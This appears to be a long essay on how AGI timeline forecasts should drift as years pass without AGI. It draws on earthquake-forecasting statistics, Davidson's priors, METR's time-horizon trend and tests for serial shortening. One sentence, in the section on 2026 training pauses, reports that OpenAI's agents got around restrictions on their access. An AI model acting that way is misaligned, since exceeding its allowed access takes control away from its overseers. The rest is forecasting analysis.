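Seismologists faced the same problem in the 1980s. In *The longer it has been since the last earthquake* (1989), Davis, Jackson and Kagan asked whether a long quiet period on a fault could increase the expected time to the next earthquake. They modeled the intervals between earthquakes with a lognormal distribution and re-estimated its mean and variance as the quiet continued. Both estimates grow while no earthquake happens, so the expected wait eventually grows too. They put the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield, California, within five years at about 34%, and expected it to fall with every uneventful year after 1988.

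This seems to get the physics backwards, since strain builds up steadily and brings the fault closer to breaking. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* (1997), showed that the answer depends on the assumed distribution. Their criterion uses the area under the survival curve beyond the present moment t, which they call f(t). Its first derivative is −S(t) and its second derivative is the probability density. The expected remaining wait lengthens when

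f × f″ > (f′)².

Dividing both sides by S² gives h × m > 1, where h is the hazard and m is the mean remaining time. So the mean remaining time grows whenever the hazard is greater than 1/m, which agrees with the engineers' formula m′ = h × m − 1.

Sornette and Knopoff's slope is the change in the expected remaining wait per year elapsed. The drift of the expected date is that slope plus 1, for the year that has passed. For a strictly periodic event the slope is −1, so the date does not move. For the uniform distribution it is −½, so the date moves half a year later per year. "The longer the wait, the sooner the earthquake" therefore means that the expected date moves later by less than a year per year, and waiting alone never makes that date earlier.

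The exponential is the only distribution for which elapsed time makes no difference to the mean remaining time. If the tail falls off faster than an exponential, as with a Weibull whose shape is above 1, a long enough wait shortens the mean remaining time, while a slower fall lengthens it. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one whose mean remaining time keeps growing with the wait, and treats the exponential as medium-tailed. If an AGI forecast has a heavy tail in this sense, its mean date moves later by more than a year for each year that passes without AGI.

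Under a lognormal distribution with a median of ten years and sigma 1, the mean remaining time falls at first and then rises. It starts at 16.5 years, drops to 15.3 after about two and a half years, and then grows to 17.7 after ten years and 21.9 after twenty. A forecaster with this distribution should expect the mean date to move later by less than a year per year at first and by more than a year per year after that, even if their opinion does not change.

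Sornette and Knopoff also warned that a cutoff can make the expected remaining wait shrink instead of grow. They took a power law, under which the expected remaining wait grows without limit, and ruled out all intervals beyond a maximum. Far below the maximum, the truncated distribution behaves like the original. Near it, the remaining probability is almost uniform and the expected wait shrinks. No finite set of observed intervals can establish where the maximum lies, or whether there is one, because the next interval may exceed any maximum inferred from them.

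The same thing happens to the Lomax forecast if AGI is certain to arrive within a century. The median is then 8.3 years away, and its drift falls from 2 to about 1.7. After 36 years without AGI, the drift drops below 1, so the median remaining time begins to shrink, whereas it would keep growing without the cutoff.

### Why an unknown hazard falls with waiting

Because nobody knows the hazard of AGI, a forecaster's estimate of it falls as years pass without AGI, even if the true hazard is constant. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that AGI is easy, with a constant hazard of 20% per year, or hard, with a constant hazard of 2%. The average hazard is then 11%. Five years without AGI are much more likely if AGI is hard, so after five such years the probability that AGI is easy falls to 29% and the average hazard to 7.2%. After ten years, they fall to 14% and 4.6%.

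The forecaster's median AGI date starts 9 years away. One year without AGI moves it 2.4 years later, and five such years move it about 14 years later, to 23 years from the original starting point, even though this forecaster believes that the true hazard never changes.

*Earthquake Forecasting Using Hidden Markov Models* (Chambers, Baglivo and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern in a model fitted to earthquakes in southern California and western Nevada. The model switches between a busy state, with a mean wait of 1.4 days, and a quiet one, with a mean wait of 21.1 days. After w days without an earthquake, each state's weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−w/λ), where λ is its mean wait, so the busy state loses weight much faster. If the two states start out equally likely, three days without an earthquake raise the expected remaining wait from 11 days to almost 19. The paper also proves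 that in such a model the expected remaining wait keeps rising for as long as no earthquake comes.

Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and it also misleads people in other parts of AI research. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses analyses in which an AI agent's chance of failing per minute seems to decline as a task goes on. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could produce the same curve. Likewise, a forecaster's falling hazard for AGI is not evidence about whether AGI is objectively becoming less likely each year.

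Sornette and Knopoff's treatment of an unknown rate gives a rough size for this effect. With n − 1 completed intervals and one unfinished interval, the best-fitting average interval is their total length divided by n. AGI has no completed intervals, so n = 1 and the estimated average wait is the time waited so far. Each year without AGI adds a year to the estimated remaining wait, so the forecast date moves two years later. This estimate is crude because it uses only the time waited, but a more careful method gives the same drift.

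### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone isolated since 1956 should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI. He treats each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. His method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving the first trial an even chance. Davidson objects that Laplace's rule would have made AGI 91% likely within ten years of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began.

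His version has four inputs. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly failure changes the estimate. The forecaster must also choose when the clock starts and what counts as a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v).

A first-trial probability of 1/N with v virtual successes means v successes in vN imaginary trials. Adding n real failures makes the fraction v / (vN + n), which is the same expression. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives two matching examples. After 100 failures, a chance that started at 1/100 falls to 1/200 with one virtual success and to 1/110 with ten.

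Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. By the start of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the chance of sixteen more failures was 363/379, which leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036. That matches his published figure. By the start of 2026 there had been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the coming year was 1/370, less than a fifth below the initial 1/300.

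With one virtual success, the median number of further trials is N + n − 1, or 369 years in this case. After another failure, the median is 370 years, counted from one year later, so the forecast date moves two years later. The first-trial probability and the starting date both have a large effect on the date itself, but the drift is exactly two years per year for any values of them. If the clock starts in 2000 with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the median date is 125 years away and still moves two years later each year.

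The drift depends on the number of virtual successes, v. When the chance of success per trial is small, the distribution is close to a Lomax distribution with shape v, and its median moves 2^(1/v) years later for each year that AGI does not arrive. That is four years if v is 0.5, the lower end of the range Davidson prefers for AGI, and 1.07 years if v is 10.

The number v also measures how certain the forecaster is about the hazard. The standard deviation of the hazard is about 1/√v times its mean. A forecaster whose best guess is 8% per year, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, has v = 1 and a drift of 2. If the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, v is 4 and the drift is 1.2.

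Besides calendar years, Davidson counts trials by researcher-years and by the computing power used in the largest AI systems, with each 1% increase as one trial. With one virtual success, the drift is then twice the ratio of today's trials per year to the trials per year around the median date. Steady exponential growth produces a constant number of trials per year, so the drift remains two. The drift is larger if growth slows before the median date, and it drops below one only if trials come more than twice as fast by then as they do today.

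Davidson intended the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems have become and how quickly they are improving, which many forecasters would consider the most important evidence. Forecasters should therefore not apply a drift of two to a date that depends mostly on recent progress.

### The case for a rising hazard

If capability depends on computing power and developers use more of it each year, AGI should become more likely with each year that passes without it. Suppose the computing power needed for AGI lies somewhere in the next ten factors of ten, with each factor equally likely. If developers cover half a factor of ten per year, the arrival date is uniform over twenty years. This is the uniform row of the table, where the hazard rises from 5% to 10% by the median and the drift is half a year.

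This argument only works if the growth rate lasts. If the rate halves after ten years, the probability per year beyond the median also halves, and the drift doubles to a full year. Spending on AI can't multiply indefinitely, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to estimate when spending growth will slow.

Extrapolating capabilities leads to a steeper hazard. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at essentially everything. A forecaster who extends a trend line to the human level and allows for some error around the crossing date gets a roughly normal distribution for that date. *Optimal Latency-Oriented Scheduling in Parallel Queuing Systems* (2021) notes that the hazard of a normal distribution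 rises throughout, as do those of Weibull and gamma distributions with a shape parameter above 1. While the crossing date is several years off, a year without AGI should hardly move the forecast.

Published models assume different hazards. Epoch AI collected forecasts of AGI or transformative AI that were current in 2022, with the probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The forecasts are old and their definitions vary, but the probabilities are enough to calculate the average hazard in each period. In the table, the first period begins at the start of 2022.

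| Forecast | Median | Hazard to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Initial drift of the median, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.03 years |
| Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast | 2040 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| Cotra's "biological anchors" model | 2052 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 2059 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.0 |
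| Davidson's combined prior | after 2100 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | above 3, unless the hazard later recovers |

In the model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, AGI arrives when the last of several technologies that do not yet exist is developed. There is almost no chance of that soon, so a year without AGI provides almost no information. Biological anchors estimates the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with brains and evolution, then projects when developers could afford it. Its hazard rises as developers become able to afford the more likely amounts and falls once they have passed them. The survey's hazard is close to constant, so its median should move about one year later for each year without AGI. Davidson's combined prior has its highest hazard this decade because it depends on computing power and the number of researchers, both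 of which he expected to grow unusually fast in this period.

Epoch AI filled gaps in some of these forecasts by fitting gamma distributions, whose hazard can only rise throughout or fall throughout. Part of the hazard's shape may therefore come from the fitted curve, but the contrast between models is too large for the fitting to explain. Epoch AI attributes the heavier tails of models like Davidson's to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, while models like Cotra's extend the kind of progress already under way.

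The arguments for a rising and a falling hazard are compatible, because the hazard may rise on each theory of how AGI will come about while each year without AGI shifts belief towards the theories on which it comes late. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a trend that produces AGI between three and nine years from now, with each year equally likely, and 40% to the trend failing and the hazard being 1% per year. If the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived, the median moves as follows.

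| Years without AGI | Median date, in years from the original forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 78 |

The forecast looks stable for five years, then moves by eight years in a single year and by another sixty in the next three. Someone who tracked the median could easily conclude that a new discovery had made the forecaster lose faith in the trend, though the original distribution already implied every one of these moves. Davidson found a milder version of this pattern when he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps. The chance of success per trial began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined.

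A hump of this kind seems the most plausible shape for a forecaster who takes current trends seriously but doubts that they must lead to AGI. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast also has one, with the highest hazard between 2029 and 2033. The drift for such a forecaster is small at first and large later, so an estimate of the drift from one year should not be used for the next five.

### Forecasts that include "never" or stop at 2100

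A chance that AGI never comes also makes the hazard fall, because each year without AGI raises the probability that it never will. If the median is again ten years away, with a 20% chance of never and a constant hazard otherwise, one year without AGI moves the median date later by 1.4 years and five years move it by 7.4, compared with 1 and 5 for the plain exponential. The chance of never rises to 29% after five years and reaches one half after fourteen, when the forecaster no longer has a median date.

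Davidson's central case starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. If we combine that with his yearly trials at 1/300, seventy failures raise the weight to 12%. The median date is then 486 years away instead of 369, and it moves 2.7 years later with each further year without AGI, instead of 2.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a date conditional on AGI arriving at all, or arriving by a fixed horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which a panel estimated the chance that most of its own members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.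 The median expert said 80%. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

The 2100 horizon works like Sornette and Knopoff's cutoff, except that it comes from the question. A constant hazard of 2.2% per year gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median of 2050 conditional on arrival by then, close to the experts' main answers. Without the horizon, the median would be about 2058 and would move one year later for each year without AGI. The conditional median moves only 0.83 years later, because it must stay before 2100 however long AGI takes. Its drift would fall to 0.63 by 2075 and approach one half near 2100, as it would for a uniform distribution.

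Conditioning on arrival by 2100 distorts the experts' implied hazard. Over the whole distribution, their average hazard is about 1.8% per year until 2039, 2.6% from 2039 to 2050, 2.7% from 2050 to 2065 and 2.0% from 2065 to 2100. Conditional on arrival by 2100, the first three figures become 2.3%, 3.7% and 4.6%, and the hazard then rises without limit as 2100 approaches. A reader who used only the conditional dates would conclude that the experts expect a steadily rising hazard, but their full answers imply a lower average hazard after 2065.

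Suppose 2039 begins without AGI. A quarter of the conditional distribution has gone, so the conditional median moves from 2050 to the old 62.5th percentile. In the full distribution that percentile is where the running total reaches 50%, so it is also the old unconditional median. The new unconditional median is the date where the total used to reach 60%, which is 2065. The two moves together therefore cover exactly the fifteen years from 2050 to 2065. If the yearly probability falls by a third over that stretch, in a straight line, the conditional median moves by 6.8 years and the unconditional one by 8.2. (These quartiles are medians of many people's answers, so no single expert need hold this distribution.)

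The conditional date does not show a second revision. The chance of AGI before 2100 should also fall over the same wait, from 80% to 75%, because ruling out the 20 percentage points assigned to those years leaves 60 points for AGI before 2100 out of a remaining total of 80. A panel that still gave a conditional median of 2050 and a probability of 80% in 2039 would have become more optimistic about both, but someone comparing only the dates would notice only the change in the median.

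## Deciding what counts as no news

So far, the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive during the year. In a real year, they would also see which models companies released, how those models did in tests, and whether a particular breakthrough they were waiting for had happened. Someone who says that "nothing happened" may mean only that AGI did not arrive, that an expected step towards it failed to appear, or that progress went exactly as expected. A forecaster should respond differently to each.

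Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the theory that a current trend will lead to AGI in about six years, and 40% to the theory that the trend will stall and AGI will take 50 years on average. The forecaster's mean estimate is then 23.6 years from now. Neither theory allows AGI within the first year. Under the first theory, the trend is certain to continue this year, while under the second it has a 50% chance of stalling this year.

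| What the forecaster learns in the first year | Chance | New mean, in years from the start | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that AGI has not arrived | 100% | 23.6 | none |
| The trend continued | 80% | 17 | 6.6 years earlier |
| The trend stalled | 20% | 50 | 26.4 years later |

The last two rows average out to the first. The date moves 6.6 years earlier only because a trend the forecaster had doubted continued, though an observer might look for a breakthrough to explain the change.

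### A milestone on the way to AGI

Now suppose that AGI needs two advances, one after the other. Each has a constant hazard of 10% per year while researchers work on it, so each takes ten years on average and the mean arrival date for AGI starts 20 years away.

Perhaps nobody can tell when researchers have made the first advance, because its importance will only become clear later. At the start AGI is two advances away and can't arrive at once. Its hazard is zero, and so is the drift of the mean date. As the years pass without AGI, the first advance becomes more likely to be finished. After t years the chance that it is still missing is

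p = 1 / (1 + t/10).

After five years, p is two thirds. The hazard of AGI is then a third of 10%, or 3.3% per year, and the mean remaining time is two thirds of 20 years plus a third of 10, or 16.7 years. Multiplying the two gives a no-arrival drift of 0.56 years per year. At any time t, the drift in this model is 1 − p².

If everyone can see the first advance when it happens, and it has not happened yet, the forecaster still faces two ten-year waits. The remaining time stays at 20 years, so from the first day the forecast date moves one year later for each year without progress.

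| Years without AGI | Mean date if the first advance is hidden | Drift per year | Mean date if it is visible and missing | Drift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 0.17 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 0.56 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 0.75 | 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 0.89 | 40 | 1 |

The two forecasters agree about how AGI will come about and disagree only because one of them has seen more. When the first advance appears, the forecaster who can see it immediately moves the date ten years earlier. At the start, the advance has a 10% chance per year of appearing, so on average this moves the date one year earlier per year, which exactly cancels the year of drift. The average change is therefore zero, the same as for the forecaster who can't see the advance.

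The averages also agree after five years. Imagine a thousand equally likely futures at that point. In about 607 of them, neither advance has come, and a forecaster who can see the milestone puts AGI at year 25. In about 303, only the first has come, and the same forecaster puts AGI at year 15. In the other 90, AGI already exists. Across the 910 futures without AGI, this forecaster's average date is year 21.7, which matches the date given by the forecaster who can't see the milestone.

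This balance gives a general rule for the mean date. While neither AGI nor the milestone has arrived,

no-progress drift = h × m + g × D,

where h and m are the hazard of AGI and the mean remaining time, both judged with the milestone still missing. The hazard of the milestone is g, and D is the number of years by which seeing it would bring the date forward. Suppose h × m is one year per year, the milestone has a hazard of 30% and its arrival would move the date five years earlier. Each year without either should then move the date 2.5 years later.

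Forecasters rarely publish g and D, but a recent case comes close. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

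If METR had found nothing unusual, Lifland should have moved his forecast later by about six weeks. This assumes that the surprise had the full 4% probability and moved his mean date three years earlier. To balance that, the other 96% of cases must move the date later by 0.04 × 36 / 0.96, or 1.5 months. His figures are medians, for which the balance is only approximate.

Zvi objects that people should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. A forecaster who believed them would have given METR's finding a probability much higher than 4%. That forecaster would have revised their AGI date less when the finding came, but would have had to move it later by more if the finding had not come. Outsiders can't easily judge how surprising the finding should have been, because Anthropic redacted the most important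 evidence.

To use the no-progress drift, a critic has to know which milestone the forecaster was expecting, and how confidently. Some imaginable breakthrough fails to appear every year, so a critic who picks the milestone afterwards can make almost any forecaster look too slow to move the date later. The no-arrival drift is the safer correction for most published series because it leaves the effect of milestones, whether reached or missed, in the net revision, where readers can debate it separately.

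### Progress on schedule

Someone who extrapolates a measured trend expects a long series of small milestones, each with a date. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures that length in human working time, by timing people on a large suite of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the rate on the original chart as one doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

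Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI will arrive after ten more doublings. At four months each, that is 40 months away. After a year on schedule, seven doublings remain, which will take 28 months, so the forecast date has not moved. The next table shows other possible years, first assuming that the old pace returns and then assuming that the past year's pace continues.

| Doublings in the year | Doublings left | Change in the date if the old pace returns | Change if the new pace continues |
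|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| 3 (on schedule) | 7 | none | none |
| 2 | 8 | 4 months later | 20 months later |
| 0 | 10 | 12 months later | no date at all |

If benchmark scores did not improve for a year, this forecaster would therefore move their AGI date at least a year later, even though nobody expected AGI to arrive in that time. Most people would fall between the last two columns, depending on how much weight they give to one year's data.

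Falling behind can move the forecast later by more than the table implies. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wrote that a year of data should on average make its forecast more certain, but that the forecast might become less certain if its dates appear to be moving later. One reason it gave is that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly further into the future. Doublings that slip into those years take longer.

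The example assumed that the forecaster knew exactly how many doublings AGI needs, but nobody knows that. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of further doublings from 4 to 16, the median is again ten doublings, or 40 months. One year on schedule brings only three doublings, which rules out none of these numbers, so the date doesn't move. A second year without AGI rules out every number below six and moves the median four months later, and a third moves it another six months. On-schedule results therefore leave the date nearly unchanged only until the trend reaches the range where AGI might have arrived.

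Forecasters checking whether the time horizon is on schedule can measure its growth rate more easily than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If ten doublings each took 10% longer, they would finish four months later. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or nearly five months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time might be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not test.

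Equal multiples of task length may also differ in how hard they are for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A schedule based largely on the years when models crossed this easier range may be too fast for later years.

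The more serious doubt is whether the chart tracks the abilities AI still lacks for AGI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that the benchmark greatly overstates the tasks AI can handle there. At 80% reliability, he writes, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Over those months, a forecaster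 following METR's chart could leave the AGI date alone while another following OpenAI's internal tasks moved it later. Each would have responded correctly to their own indicator, but they would disagree about which indicator leads to AGI.

A schedule also has to be the forecaster's own. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough to bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by that August. That jump did not happen, though the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress in 2025 was faster than the historical trend, but it was still evidence against the very fast progress he had thought possible.

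*AI 2027* shows the same thing in reverse. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, while in April AI Futures Project had put Kokotajlo's median for it in mid-2028. Falling behind the scenario was therefore not a reason to move the dates later, because events were still ahead of the forecast.

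### Forecasts that assume full speed

A trend can also fall behind because people decide to slow down. The August 2026 dates from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody does, but they admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The earlier dates may therefore rest on a different assumption, so a reader should not count all of the difference between them and the August dates as a revision.

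If everyone stopped work on AI for a month, the full-speed date would move one month later whatever hazard the forecaster assumed, because all the remaining work would start a month later. The ordinary drift applies only to months of work, because paused months contain no failed attempts to build AGI and so are not evidence that it is difficult. With a drift of half a year per year, ten months of work and two of pause move the date 5 + 2 = 7 months later, while treating the whole year as ordinary waiting would give six. With a drift of two years per year, the correct figure is 22 months, and treating the whole year as ordinary waiting would give 24.

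The pauses of 2026 were smaller than that. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and in September it halted training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Other companies kept developing theirs. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by November. It is unclear exactly how much time OpenAI lost, but a delay of more than a month or two to the whole field seems unlikely.

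An unconditional date, which forecasts when AGI will actually arrive, should respond more strongly, because a pause also suggests that there will be others. Suppose that in August a forecaster put AGI in January 2030 at full speed and expected six months of deliberate delay, for an unconditional date of July 2030. By November the field has lost one month, and the forecaster now expects ten more months of delay. Leaving aside the ordinary drift, the full-speed date becomes February 2030 and the unconditional date December 2030. One has moved by a month and the other by five. (If the August forecast meant full speed from August onwards, it described a world without the pause, and its date need not move at all.)

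The reason for a pause can also be news. OpenAI stopped training after its agents got around restrictions on what they could access, and such agents may be more capable than the forecaster had assumed. The forecaster might then move the full-speed date earlier and the unconditional date later. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. If companies and governments followed this advice, the futures with the earliest full-speed dates would also have the longest delays.

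### When people dispute whether AGI has arrived

Every calculation so far assumes that the forecaster can tell whether AGI exists, which is no longer obvious. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the AI systems of the time should already count as AGI, while others use a stricter standard. If AGI might arrive without being generally recognized, a year that ends with people disputing whether it exists is weaker evidence for a later date than a year that clearly ends without AGI.

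Take the forecaster from the beginning, with a mean 20 years away and a 5% chance of arrival this year. If AGI does arrive, let q be the chance that people are still disputing it when the year ends. If it does not arrive, assume for now that the dispute certainly continues. The year then ends in dispute with probability 0.95 + 0.05q, and the chance that AGI is nevertheless already here is

0.05q / (0.95 + 0.05q).

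The mean date now has to include the chance that AGI arrived unrecognised. The revision still follows the original formula, R = P × L / (1 − P), but P is now the chance of an arrival that people recognise, which is 0.05 × (1 − q).

| Chance that an arrival would go unrecognised (q) | Chance that AGI is already here after a disputed year | Revision of the mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.03 years later |
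| 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5.0% | none |

If people would fail to recognise AGI's arrival half the time, the drift is half as large. In the last row, the dispute would continue whether or not AGI had arrived, so the fact that it continues is not evidence either way.

People may also declare AGI too early. If there is a 20% chance of a premature consensus in a year without AGI, the dispute continues in only 80% of such years, so continued dispute is weaker evidence that AGI has not arrived. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of continued dispute if AGI has arrived (q) divided by the chance if it has not. When q is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Using this ratio in place of q reduces the revision from 0.50 years to 0.37.

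A precise definition helps if outsiders can observe the event. Zvi lists several events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including the development of a system with certain capabilities, its effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A company could build the system in secret, and people might not notice when their decisions stopped mattering. The Forecasting Research Institute's question avoids this problem because it is about agreement among the institute's own panel, and it will be clear whether the panel agrees.

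The drawback is that the forecast is now about the agreement, which may come well after AGI. This makes it a two-stage model in which the first stage, the arrival of AGI, is hidden. If AGI has a constant hazard of 5% per year and agreement takes another two years on average, the mean date of agreement is 22 years away and at first does not drift. After one year without agreement, it is moving later by about 0.4 years per year. After five years, it is moving by about 0.9 years per year, because an AGI that had arrived in the first year or two would probably have been generally recognized by then.

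## How much stronger the evidence from repeated shortening becomes

A run of revisions that each move the forecast date earlier, or serial shortening, understates how much the forecaster's view has changed. The net revision, or the observed revision minus the no-arrival drift, corrects for this. If the date moves r years earlier in a year when waiting alone would have moved it b years later, the net revision is r + b years earlier. The move that needs explaining is therefore larger than the published one by a factor of

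(r + b) / r.

| Published shortening per year (r) | Factor if the drift is 0.5 | If the drift is 1 | If the drift is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Suppose a forecast date should drift one year later for each year that AGI does not arrive. A forecaster who instead moves the date half a year earlier each year has responded to news worth a year and a half, three times the change in the published dates. For a forecaster who moves the date eight years earlier in one year, the same drift adds only an eighth. The correction therefore matters most for slow, steady runs of shortening that attract little attention.

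A date can move later and still have a net revision towards earlier AGI. With a drift of one year, a date that moves four months later has a net revision of eight months earlier.

An error in the drift also matters more when shortening is slow. If b could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the net revision is between 1 and 2.5 years for the forecaster with r = 0.5, and between 8.5 and 10 years for the one with r = 8. The net revision over several years is the sum of the yearly net revisions, with the drift recalculated each time from the latest forecast, because changing the distribution usually changes the drift too.

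### Favourable news or a faulty forecaster

Some people conclude from repeated shortening that the news over the period favoured earlier AGI. Others conclude that the forecaster updates irrationally, for instance by taking years to absorb evidence that should have moved the date at once.

The correction directly strengthens the case that the news was favourable. If the forecaster reasons properly and the net revision is 1.5 years earlier, then what they learned, apart from the absence of AGI, moved the date 1.5 years earlier. "News" here includes new arguments and corrected mistakes. But a changed definition of AGI or new panel members can produce a net revision without any news.

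Concluding that the forecaster is irrational also requires knowing how much rational revisions should vary. A rational mean date is a martingale, so its net revisions should average zero, but this doesn't determine how widely they spread. A net revision of three years is ordinary for someone whose revisions are typically four years, but very surprising for someone whose revisions are typically three months.

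Accepting one conclusion also somewhat weakens the case for the other. If the forecaster is slow to update, some of this year's net revision is a response to old evidence, so the repeated shortening is weaker evidence about how well AI has been doing lately.

### Ten shortenings in a row

The effect on the case for irrationality is easiest to see in an idealised test where a forecaster revises the mean date once a year. In this test, as long as AGI does not arrive, a rational forecaster's revisions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 years.

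Someone who ignores the drift assumes that these revisions average zero. Each revision then has an even chance of moving the date earlier, and ten shortenings in a row have a probability of 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. With a drift of half a year, the average revision moves the date half a year later. A revision moves it earlier only if the news outweighs the drift, which has a probability of Φ(−0.5/2), or 40.1%. Ten shortenings in a row then have a probability of 0.401^10, or about 1 in 9,200.

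Including the drift makes the run nine times less likely. The size of this effect depends on the ratio of the drift to the standard deviation.

| Drift per year | Standard deviation | Chance that one revision is earlier | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.5 years | 5 years | 46% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 1 in 128,000 |
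| 2 | 2 | 16% | 1 in 99 million |

These figures give the probability of the run if the forecaster is rational, not the probability that the forecaster is rational. Working that out also requires knowing how likely the run would be if the forecaster were not rational. The figures also don't account for how the reader came across the series. Among a thousand independent forecasters with no drift, about one would produce such a run, and people would talk about that one.

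Comparing two specific hypotheses helps, and it also takes account of how large the revisions were. Let the rival hypothesis be a slow forecaster who is still working through old evidence, so that the revisions have the same standard deviation but average one year earlier. For a revision of x years, where a negative x is earlier, the likelihood ratio in favour of the slow forecaster is

exp{ [(x − b)² − (x + 1)²] / 8 },

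where 8 is twice the variance. For ten revisions, one multiplies the ten ratios together.

| Size of each of the ten revisions | Likelihood ratio ignoring the drift | With a drift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years earlier | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 1 year earlier | 3.5 | 17 |
| 3 years earlier | 520 | 30,000 |

A reader who starts out thinking the forecaster is ten times more likely to be rational than slow, and then sees ten one-year shortenings, should put the chance that the forecaster is slow at 26% without the drift and 62% with it. The ten shortenings of about five weeks each slightly favor the rational forecaster in both columns, although a test that counts only the direction of each change would give the same result for all three rows.

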